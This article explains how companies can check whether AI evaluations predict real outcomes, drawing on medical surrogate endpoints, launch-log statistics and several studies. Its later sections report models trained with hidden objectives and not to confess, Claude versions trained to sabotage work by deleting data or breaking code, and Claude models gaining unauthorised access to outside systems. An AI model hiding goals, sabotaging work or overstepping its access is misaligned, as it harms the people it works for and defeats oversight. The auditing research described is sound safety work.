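A company that has tested many similar changes in live experiments can compare each change's evaluation effect (how much it moved the proxy score) with its live effect (how much it moved the deployment outcome). If evaluation effects have reliably predicted live effects, the company may be able to ship the next change on its evaluation effect alone. Most companies instead validate an evaluation by checking that an automated judge agrees with people, which doesn't show whether they can skip the live experiment.

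### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Suppose a judge marks whether a support assistant's replies are correct, and its verdicts match those of human raters 95% of the time. A new version of the assistant looks up more records before it answers, so more of its replies are correct, and both the judge and the raters score it higher. But each reply takes 20 seconds longer, and more customers give up and phone instead. The judge is as accurate as before, but neither its scores nor the raters' account for the delay, so the scores rise even though a smaller share of customers get help.

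Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which an evaluation can be valid:

| Level | What the evidence compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge's and people's verdicts on the same replies | The judge scores replies as people would |
| Cross-system | Benchmark scores and human preferences for different systems | The benchmark ranks systems as people would |
| Unit | Score and outcome for the same users within one experiment | The change affects users only through what the score measures |
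| Trial | Evaluation effects and live effects of many past changes | A gain in the score predicts a gain in real use |

Companies usually have evidence for the first two levels, but they need evidence for the fourth to skip the live experiment. The unit level is hard to check for AI products because evaluation scores come from prepared tasks and live outcomes come from users, so no single user has both. The trial level avoids this problem because the effects on the score and on the live outcome are measured for each change rather than for each user.

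Schultzberg also proves that validity at the unit level neither implies nor requires validity at the trial level. For example, every change could affect users only through its score, but a higher score could help users after half of the changes and hurt them after the other half. The evaluation would then pass the unit-level test in every experiment, but we couldn't use a gain in the score to predict whether the next change will help.

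### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that stand in for outcomes such as survival. The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with these irregularities had almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications, so doctors expected that suppressing the irregularities would save lives. Three drugs suppressed them, and US regulators approved all three for severe cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

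The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The investigators gave patients one of the drugs. If it suppressed a patient's irregular heartbeats, they randomly assigned that patient to the drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had improved in everyone they compared. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died during an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo. The risk was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial.

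Statisticians call such a result the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Fleming and DeMets think the most important explanation is that treatments also act through unintended mechanisms that the surrogate doesn't capture. The slower support assistant harms customers in the same way.

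In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when a surrogate is good enough. Roughly, it must correlate with the true outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Only the first condition is usually easy to check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, the evidence supporting surrogates tends to be stronger when it comes from individual patients than when it comes from treatments.

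Researchers therefore began to compare whole trials. They plot each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome and measure how closely the two are correlated (*Surrogate endpoints in oncology*). If the correlation is only moderate, German assessors use the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which they can still infer an effect on the outcome (*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*). Schultzberg applies this method to AI products, with past changes in place of trials.

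A single disagreement between a surrogate and the outcome is weak evidence that the surrogate is invalid. In simulations with a valid surrogate, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. Similarly, a company shouldn't abandon an evaluation just because one change scored well on it but showed no significant effect on users.

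### Deriving the ship/test/reject rule

Schultzberg's rule starts from a limit on risk, say 10%. The company ships a change if, given its evaluation effect, the probability that it harms the live outcome is at most 10%. It rejects a change if the probability that it helps is at most 10%, and it sends everything in between to a live experiment. To calculate these probabilities from past changes, Schultzberg makes four assumptions:

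- The past changes and the next one belong to the same class, so that the relationship between the two effects carries over.
- The errors in the two measurements average out to zero and are unrelated to each other. This is plausible if the evaluation and the live experiment use different data.
- The company knows the standard error of each measurement.
- The true effects follow a joint normal distribution. The live effect then rises, on average, in a straight line with the evaluation effect, with equal scatter everywhere along the line.

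The first is the strongest assumption, and Schultzberg makes the last for mathematical convenience.

#### The support-agent example

The paper applies the rule to an invented AI support agent with a log of 200 past changes. The evaluation effect is the change in the share of replies that resolve a ticket correctly. The live effect is the change in the share of customer tickets resolved without a handover to staff or renewed contact within seven days. All effects are in percentage points.

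| | Evaluation effect | Live effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average over past changes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the measured effects | 5 | 0.18 |
| Part of it due to noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |

The covariance of the two effects is 0.465. Noise doesn't change it on average, because the two errors are unrelated, but noise does inflate both variances. A company that ignored this would calculate a squared correlation of

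0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

Subtracting the noise from each variance gives the true figure:

0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

A relationship that looks weak in a launch log can therefore be fairly strong. For comparison, *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* counted a surrogate as valid if its squared correlation across trials was at least 0.6.

The evaluation effect of the next change, x, will be noisy too, so the prediction has to use the larger variance of 5:

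expected live effect = 0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (x − 0.5)

Using 5 instead of 4 makes the slope flatter, which is the same correction as shrinking the score of the best of ten versions. The true live effect varies around its expected value with a variance of 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.0468, or a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The normal distribution then gives the probability of harm.

| Measured evaluation effect | Expected live effect | Probability of harm |
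|---|---|---|
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% |

For the risk to be 10%, the expected live effect must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Solving 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5) = 0.277 gives the upper threshold, x = 2.94. Replacing 0.277 with −0.277 gives the lower one, x = −3.02. The company ships changes above +2.94, rejects those below −3.02 and tests the rest.

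Measured evaluation effects in this class average 0.5, with a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. About 14% of changes are therefore above the upper threshold and 6% below the lower one, so the rule settles 20% and leaves 80% for live experiments. Most of the shipped changes are well above the threshold, so only 4.9% of them do harm. The shipped changes raise the resolution rate by an average of 0.38 points.

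Even this good evaluation settles only one change in five, and a live experiment alone would hardly do better by the same standard. The example assumes that a typical experiment measures the live effect with a standard error of 0.3 points. Most true effects are small compared with that error, so the experiment would reduce the risk of a wrong decision to 10% for only about 21% of changes. For changes that the evaluation doesn't settle, the company would do best to combine the live result with the evaluation or run a larger experiment.

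The share of changes that the rule settles depends heavily on the strength of the relationship. The rule would settle 3% of changes with a squared correlation of 0.3 and 43% with 0.9. Halving the evaluation's standard error also helps, because it lowers the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

The 10% limit applies only to the direction of the effect on one outcome. A company may accept a 10% chance of resolving slightly fewer tickets, but not a 10% chance of leaking customers' account details, so it needs separate evidence about harms that the live outcome doesn't measure.

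### How the rule performs with a limited history

The thresholds above assume that the company knows the true averages, variances and covariance, but it has to estimate them from its launch log. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 such logs of each size, with a squared correlation of 0.6 and a risk limit of 5%.

| Past changes in the log | Shipped changes that do harm, on average | Logs whose rule exceeded the 5% limit |
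|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The averages are reassuring, but a company has only one log and can't tell whether that log has given it an unusually bad rule. Under the worst rule in these simulations, 16.8% of shipped changes did harm. A company with 100 past changes could protect itself by calculating the thresholds for a stricter limit than it needs. It should also be careful about revising a change until it just passes, because this concentrates shipped changes near the threshold, where the risk is highest.

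These simulations satisfy all four assumptions. Schultzberg also ran simulations that broke some of them, with 200 past changes and a limit of 10%. The rule still worked well when effects were unusually large or skewed. But when one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, 26% of shipped changes did harm, even though the estimated overall squared correlation was nearly right. Using the same conversations for the evaluation and the live experiment is also risky, because their errors are then correlated, which makes the evaluation look better than it is. When that correlation was 0.5, the estimated squared correlation was 0.98 instead of 0.6, and 11.6% of shipped changes did harm.

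A launch log can also be misleading if it contains only changes that had already passed an evaluation. Suppose the true evaluation effects have a variance of 1 and noise adds 0.5, so the measured effects have a variance of 1.5. If the company ran live experiments only on changes with above-average scores, the variance in its log falls to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise then gives an estimate of 0.05 for the true variance, instead of 1. In Schultzberg's example, this error makes a squared correlation of 0.6 appear to be 1. A different calculation corrects it, but the company has to know which screening rule it used.

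### Headlines from the Upworthy archive

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from a public archive of experiments by Upworthy, a US media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The analysis covers 183 headline changes after exclusions. For the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to attract a click.

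Measurement noise would have lowered the squared correlation only to about 68% of its true value. Even after correcting for that noise, the squared correlation was only 0.023. With a risk limit of 10%, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points to ship without a live experiment, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore sent all 183 changes to a live experiment.

The result shows that the rule approves no changes when a precisely measured score doesn't predict the live outcome. It doesn't show that language models are bad at predicting clicks, because Schultzberg asked the judge about clarity, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. Because the rule approved nothing, the analysis also can't test whether the changes it approves are safe to ship. The 183 changes fall into ten classes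 of 9 to 27, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within any class.

### Pooling unlike changes

A company with few past changes of each kind may want to combine them, but this can create a relationship that doesn't exist within any kind. Suppose half of a log consists of prompt edits, which lower both the score and the live outcome by 3 points on average. The other half consists of model upgrades, which raise both by 3 points. Within each half, the two effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so the evaluation is useless for choosing among edits or among upgrades. In the combined log, the difference between the halves adds 9 to both variances and to the covariance, and the squared correlation is

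9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The evaluation has learned to tell upgrades from edits, which the company could do without it.

Schultzberg also simulated two classes of changes with squared correlations of 0.72 and 0.02, or 0.27 when combined. With a limit of 5%, a single rule for both classes shipped 9.8% of the changes in the weaker class, and 10.6% of those shipped changes did harm. Under a rule for the weaker class alone, a change would have needed a gain of 13.5 points to ship without a live experiment, and every change would have gone to one.

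In medicine, cholesterol is a surrogate that works for some treatments and not for others. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. Anyone who had used the earlier trials to predict simvastatin's effect on mortality from its effect on cholesterol would have been wrong.

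Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before estimating the relationship. The company can then check whether the relationship has the same slope in each class, and whether it predicts the live effects of past changes not used in the estimate. Neither check reliably finds a hidden group like the one in the simulation. Narrower classes are less likely to contain such a group, but they include fewer past changes, which makes the thresholds less accurate.

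### Auditing changes that ship untested

Once a company adopts the rule, it stops running live experiments on the changes with the highest and lowest scores, so it has no data on whether the changes it ships without an experiment still help. In the support-agent example, it would measure live effects only for changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94. Schultzberg proves that these data are compatible with any rate of harm, from 0% to 100%, among the changes shipped this way.

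Shipping without a live experiment is riskier if developers learn to make changes that score well with the judge but do nothing for customers. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period and ships about 19 of them without a live experiment. From the seventh period on, once true gains on the evaluation exceeded 2 points, larger gains went with worse live outcomes. The harmful share of shipped changes rose to 31%, or about six per period. Monitoring the remaining live experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

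The remedy is to pick some of the shipped changes at random and measure their live effects anyway. When the simulated company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four periods. After the relationship broke down, it shipped 23 harmful changes per run instead of 59. The selection has to be random because a team that chose which changes to audit might pick the ones it was already unsure about.

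An audit doesn't delay the launch, since the company can ship the change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. But audits reduce the number of experiments saved. In the support-agent example, the rule saves about 20 live experiments per 100 changes, and auditing 40% of the 14 shipped changes adds back five or six. A single audit is nearly uninformative, because individual results scatter around their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, about as large as the average gain of 0.38 points the company expects from shipped changes. With 16 audits, the standard error of the average falls to 0.09 points, which is small enough for the company to notice if most of the expected gain has disappeared.

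The company can audit rejected changes in the same way. Without such audits, it never learns which good ideas its evaluation has thrown out.

### Judge scores and customer satisfaction at Nubank

Few organisations have published how a series of changes affected both their evaluation results and their live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) does so for Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. Its main case is an AI agent that helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. Automated judges checked the agent's conversations for failures such as not asking for a complete delivery address. The researchers had tuned the judges to match the majority verdict of three specialists, and on four of the checks the judges were right in 73% to 89% of new cases.

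The researchers compared ten new versions with the original in live use. They measured satisfaction with a survey that asks customers, right after the conversation, how likely they are to recommend the company. Two versions that reduced the judges' failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points had the largest gains in satisfaction, up to 37 points. A version that hardly changed the failure rate also had little effect on satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better evaluation results reliably predict better results with customers.

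The pattern is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for shipping without a live experiment. Gupta and colleagues give no correlation coefficient in their text, and ten versions are too few to estimate one precisely. Even with a measured correlation of 0.9 and independent versions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98, or a squared correlation of 0.39 to 0.95. Later versions built on earlier ones, so they were not independent.

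The researchers also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions before live use, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them. The original agent could only look up help articles and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track a delivery and order a new card. The correlation therefore comes partly from major new abilities, and it may not hold for small gains from rewording an instruction.

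Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the company couldn't apply one agent's rule to another. An agent for overdue debts raised satisfaction by 40 points, while the failure rate measured by the judges fell by only 3.5 points. For an agent that explains credit limits, two of the failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges and the original agents differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a company that relied on one product's history would have badly misjudged the other's gain in satisfaction.

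Nubank used the evaluations more cautiously than a full ship/test/reject rule requires. It screened out weak versions and launched the others to 1% of traffic before expanding them. This is sensible with so short a history, because a mistaken rejection deprives the company of an improvement but doesn't expose customers to a worse agent.

Most organisations have even fewer comparable launches. A team that completes one live experiment a week on the same kind of change would need nearly four years to collect 200, and by then its model and its customers would probably have changed. Even in the Upworthy archive, which has more than 32,000 experiments, Schultzberg found at most 27 usable changes per class in the part he analysed. The rule is therefore realistic mainly for companies that run hundreds of similar experiments a year. Others can start a usable log by recording, for every launch, the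 two effects, their standard errors, the kind of change and any screening it had to pass.

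## Test whether an evaluation that looks adequate is misleading

An evaluation can give precise, repeatable scores that match the real results a company already has, and still lead the company to choose the wrong option. The company can check for this in five steps. The first takes almost no effort, but has to be done before collecting any new data.

### Write down the forecast first

Suppose a company's support assistant resolves 78% of real conversations. A test with simulated customers predicts 84% for a new version, and the company plans to release it. Before trying the new version on anyone, the company writes down three things:

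- the forecast, which is that the new version will resolve 84% of real conversations;
- the tolerated error, say 5 points in either direction;
- the result that would change the decision, here a real rate below 78%.

How much error to tolerate should depend on the decision. The forecast could be 6 points too high before the release became a mistake, so a tolerance of 5 points is reasonable. If the forecast had been 80%, an error of 5 points could have reversed the decision.

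A written forecast stops the company from choosing its tolerance after seeing the result, but it can't show that the company is measuring the wrong outcome, such as resolved conversations when customers mainly care about delays.

### Measure the recommended option in real use

It is most useful to measure the option that the simplified model recommends, because the model's accuracy on other options may not carry over to that one. For example, the coding agent's simulation matched real costs at up to 50 edits, but its estimate was far too low at 316 edits, the number it recommended. If another option came close in the test, the company should measure that one too.

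In the example, the company tries the new version on 30 real conversations, and the assistant resolves 24 of them, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points, so the 95% interval is about 66% to 94%. The result doesn't differ significantly from the forecast of 84% or from 70%, at which the new version would be much worse than the old one. Many people would still call this agreement with the forecast. To show agreement, the company needs the whole interval to lie within the tolerated error of the forecast, between 79% and 89%.

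For an interval of ±m around a rate of 80%, the number of trials is

n = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / m)²

An interval of ±5 points takes about 246 conversations. That is barely enough, because an interval 10 points wide fits between 79% and 89% only if the measured rate is almost exactly 84%. To allow for a gap of 2 points between the forecast and the measured rate, the company needs an interval of ±3 points, which takes about 683 conversations.

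Ruling out rare failures takes even larger samples. If the assistant gets through 300 real conversations without leaking anyone's account details, the leak rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate has a 5% chance of producing the same result (0.99 to the power of 300). As a rule of thumb, when no failures occur, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so thirty conversations with the same customer provide much less evidence than thirty with different customers.

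#### Smart lights and a camera

The result also depends on how the company defines success and on when it checks. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, an August study of AI agents that control smart homes, sent the same commands to lights in a simulator called SimuHome and to real lights in front of a camera. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. In the real home, the number of failures depended on the definition of success:

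| Definition of success | Real failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The software reports the new state as soon as the command returns | 240 |
| The software reports the new state when the agent checks | 20 |
| The camera shows the new state when the agent checks | 42 |
| The light ends up in the right state | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera followed commands to switch a light off, and they occurred only when the check came within a quarter of a second.

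A light that goes out a fraction of a second late harms nobody, and an owner who cares only about the final state could have relied on the simulator, although no failures in 240 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1.2%. The delay matters if an agent checks a device and immediately acts on the answer. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because a failure there is harmless. They are more concerned about devices such as a space heater on a smart plug, where the plug's reported state is often the only evidence that the heater is off.

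For each kind of trial, SimVerity leads to one of three decisions:

- **Clear.** The real measurements support the simulator's pass.
- **Abstain.** The real measurements aren't good enough to judge. Before each session, for example, the researchers check that the camera can reliably tell a light that is on from one that is off. If it can't, they draw no conclusion.
- **Escalate.** Trials that passed in the simulator failed in reality, so the simulator's approval can't stand as it is.

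The researchers count abstentions separately, so that missing evidence isn't counted as agreement. They also report an interval with each failure rate, which matters because five trials without a failure are much weaker evidence than 240.

These results apply only to one home. When Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the study in an office and a second home with different devices, they found no failures in what the software reported. The devices there confirm a change before the software reports it.

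### Compare with a simple baseline

Suppose that after many more conversations, the new assistant's real success rate is 80%. The forecast of 84% was within the tolerated error, but the company would have come closer by assuming the rate would stay at the previous version's 78%. One release proves little either way, but a company with records of ten or twenty can count how often its test was more accurate than that assumption. OpenAI's deployment simulation was not more accurate on average, even though its forecasts correlated closely with the real rates. Another useful baseline is an agent that does nothing, since such agents passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

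Losing to this baseline doesn't make a test useless, since a forecast of no change can never warn of a change.

#### SimVerity's locked risk profile

Zhan and colleagues tried to predict which simulated passes would fail in reality, and compared their predictions with several baselines. Their risk profile sorts past trials by the definition of success, by details such as whether the command was to switch on or off, and by path, meaning the chain of devices involved. For each group it gives

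risk = (failures + ½) / (trials + 1)

The added terms keep a small group from getting a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. A group with 5 failures in 5 trials gets a risk of 92%, and one with no failures in 5 gets 8%. The researchers locked the profile before the test by recording its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

They tested it on a door sensor that triggers a lamp, a path they had never measured with physical devices. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better.

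| Prediction | Natural light, 36 trials | Controlled light, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every simulated pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One failure rate per path and checking time | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table of each device's response times | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile predicted failures better than the path's failure rate did in all 11 sessions, which shows that the failures were partly predictable. But the lookup table predicted them better than the profile did in seven of the eight sessions under controlled light. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a lookup works best in steady conditions and that the profile would work better when conditions change. The three sessions under natural light are too few to confirm this. Until it is confirmed, an owner who has response times for the devices should probably use the lookup in steady conditions.

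The eight sessions are also weaker evidence than they look, because six of them produced exactly the same results trial by trial.

### Vary the simulator, the judge and the assumptions

The fourth step is to repeat the comparison with a different simulated user, judge or mix of customers, and see whether the same option wins. If a different option wins, the evaluation alone can't settle the decision. If the same option wins, the result doesn't depend on what the company varied, but all the variants may share an error.

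Zhan and colleagues found such an error when they added a second smart-home simulator. It couldn't handle checks after 0.05 seconds, which ruled out 40 of 160 trials. On the other 120, it always agreed with SimuHome, even in the 21 where the camera showed that both were wrong. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the failure rate from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded those 40 trials.

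Agreement between judges has the same weakness, because it shows only that they read the conversations in the same way. Caban points out that a panel can agree perfectly even when the simulated user in those conversations poorly represents real people.

#### When a known flaw overturns the choice

If a company knows about a flaw, it can estimate how much the flaw affects each option. *SIRIS*, a November study by Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), tested whether language models can do this. Its problems are about designing servers that run language models. AI agents increasingly propose such designs and test them in simulators.

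In one problem, a machine that has read a long document can either write the reply itself or send its working data to a less busy machine. All transfers leaving a machine share one network connection. The flawed simulator gives every pair of machines its own connection, so it underestimates the delay when several transfers leave the same machine at once. The table shows the time, in seconds, within which 95% of requests finish for the two leading designs.

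| Workload | Design | Flawed simulator | Reference simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transfers | Spread replies over other machines | 2.83 | 3.03 |
| Small transfers | Keep replies on the same machine | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Large transfers | Spread replies over other machines | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Large transfers | Keep replies on the same machine | 1.82 | 1.82 |

With small transfers, the flawed simulator leaves out 0.20 seconds of delay, but spreading the replies leads by 0.64 seconds, so the omission doesn't change the choice. With large transfers, the simulator leaves out 0.41 seconds and the lead is only 0.17 seconds, so relying on it would result in a system 13% slower than the best one.

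Hwang and colleagues built 29 such pairs of problems. They treated one simulator as the truth and made seven flawed copies of it, each with a single calculation changed. For each pair, they found two workloads for which a flawed copy recommends the same design out of four, although the recommendation is correct for only one of them. A model that always accepts the copy's recommendation, or always rejects it, can solve at most one problem in each pair.

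Thirteen models received the system's specification, the designs, and the flawed simulator's code and results. Each model chose a design, then reviewed its choice and named any flaw it considered important. Each model attempted every problem three times, so the first two columns each cover 87 attempts per model.

| Model | Right when the simulator is right | Right when the simulator is wrong | Average |
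|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49% |
| Always follow the simulator | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The other seven models averaged 51% to 63%. With the reference simulator, 12 of the 13 models were right at least 97% of the time, so testing with an accurate simulator would not have revealed these differences.

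About a quarter of the answers that correctly named the flaw still chose the wrong design. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed the shared network connection in both of the workloads above. With large transfers, it estimated the true time at about 2.02 seconds and rightly changed its choice. With small transfers, it changed its choice without estimating the time, and the new choice was wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 3.03 seconds for the small-transfer workload and correctly kept the recommendation.

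Telling a model to look for flaws mostly made it reject more recommendations, whether right or wrong. When Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the specification, it corrected 59 of the 87 wrong recommendations, up from 34 without the instruction, but kept only 60 of the 87 right ones, down from 76. Asking models to compare the flaw's effect on the different designs worked better, raising the number of pairs solved from 61 to 74 out of 120 in two small follow-up experiments.

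Half of the recommendations in SIRIS are wrong, probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 10% were wrong and the models stayed as accurate on both right and wrong recommendations, GPT-6.1 Sol would choose correctly about 80% of the time (0.9 × 79% + 0.1 × 93%), while a team that always followed the simulator would be right 90% of the time. If every mistake is equally bad, it's worth letting GPT-6.1 Sol overrule the simulator only when more than about 18% of recommendations are wrong. For GPT-6 Astra, the threshold is about 8%.

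Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth is another simulator and that they haven't tested the models' choices on real hardware. They also removed problems that they couldn't settle from the evidence, so flaws in real projects may be harder to judge.

### Plant known faults

A test that finds no faults is reassuring only if it would probably have detected any that existed. The last step is to plant known faults and count how many the test finds.

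Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new assistant has a certain kind of serious fault. Its test finds 60% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 2.1%

The clean result therefore reduces the risk by a little more than half. Repeating the test helps only if it misses faults by chance. If the test doesn't include the question that triggers the fault, a second clean result doesn't reduce the risk any further.

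The 60% detection rate is also uncertain. If it comes from finding 30 of 50 planted faults, the true rate could be from 46% to 72%. The remaining probability of a fault would then be 2.8% at the low end of that range and 1.4% at the high end.

The simplest version of this step tests only the judge. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers ran three checks before relying on a judge's scores. The judge had to score known good and bad answers correctly. It had to flag at least 15% of the answers from a model already known to misbehave; otherwise, the researchers would have stopped before any further training. It also had to flag no answers from the original model, because a judge that flagged those would be reacting to style.

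#### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Testing a whole evaluation requires a model with a planted fault. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the objective. But testing with a single planted fault can't show how often a method works.

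In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

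The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many text fragments, which the suspect model then continued.

How the researchers trained a behaviour into a model mattered as much as the tool. They taught some models with documents that described the behaviour and others with conversations that demonstrated it, and they used a weaker and a stronger method to train models not to confess. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. If the company's test had these detection rates, a clean result would lower a 5% risk to 2.5% in the first case and to 3.9% in the second.

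An average over many faults also hides which ones a method misses. With chat alone, the investigator found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. When it could also read summaries of audits by Petri, it found the concern for animals in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Using two different methods is therefore likely to cover more faults than using one method twice.

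AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, since the investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour. Evaluators need to include some models without a fault, and the person judging the models shouldn't know which ones those are.

#### A blind test with saboteurs

Anthropic ran such a test of the audit it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 audit transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models had been trained to sabotage had two hours to study the results.

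He identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the two others. This is a good result, but catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a detection rate as low as 29%. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide what they were doing.

Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. Petri had given high scores to individual transcripts in which the other two sabotaged work or said they intended to, but these barely changed the average over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A company that looks only at averages could overlook a serious fault that already appears in its test results.

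#### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, while a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Evaluators also tend to plant the kinds of fault people already know about.

Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so auditors who asked for their reasons got none. In another set of 19 models, a tool that translates a model's internal calculations into words worked better on models that had kept more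 general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A test on badly damaged models would therefore have underrated the tool. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained model with the original, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but preserves more of the model's other abilities.

Evaluators should also plant faults that their summary scores don't cover. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) does this with simulations of brain activity. Two checks based on summary statistics detected every planted mismatch that affected those statistics. When the mismatch lay elsewhere, they detected only 7.5% and 6.5% of cases, barely above their false-alarm rates. Another check detected all of these mismatches.

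Natural faults may also lie in records that nobody searches. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Its search for relevant transcripts had missed a set, in which it found a fourth incident in August. If Anthropic had planted faults among the 141,000 transcripts, it would have learned how well the scan worked, but not that relevant transcripts were missing. To test the selection of transcripts as well, a company has to plant faults in the original records before anyone chooses which to scan.

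Planting faults to see whether an evaluation finds them is better at showing that the evaluation is bad than that it is good. An evaluation that misses most planted faults probably misses many natural ones too, but one that finds them all may still miss natural faults of another kind.

### Correlation, rank errors and regret

A company that has measured several options both in its test and in real use can compare the two sets of results using correlation, rank errors or regret. Correlation measures how closely test scores and real results fit a straight line. Rank errors are the pairs of options that the test puts in the wrong order. The table shows two invented cases in which the three measures give conflicting results.

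| Option | Test score | Real success, case 1 | Real success, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 74 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 65 | 68 |
| D | 75 | 70 | 62 |
| E | 70 | 68 | 55 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **Rank errors, out of 10 pairs** | | 5 | 1 |
| **Regret of choosing A** | | 0 | 6 points |

The test does poorly on correlation and rank errors in case 1, but it still leads the company to the best option. In case 2 it does very well on both measures, but its single rank error puts the two best options in the wrong order, so the company chooses an option 6 points worse than the best one.

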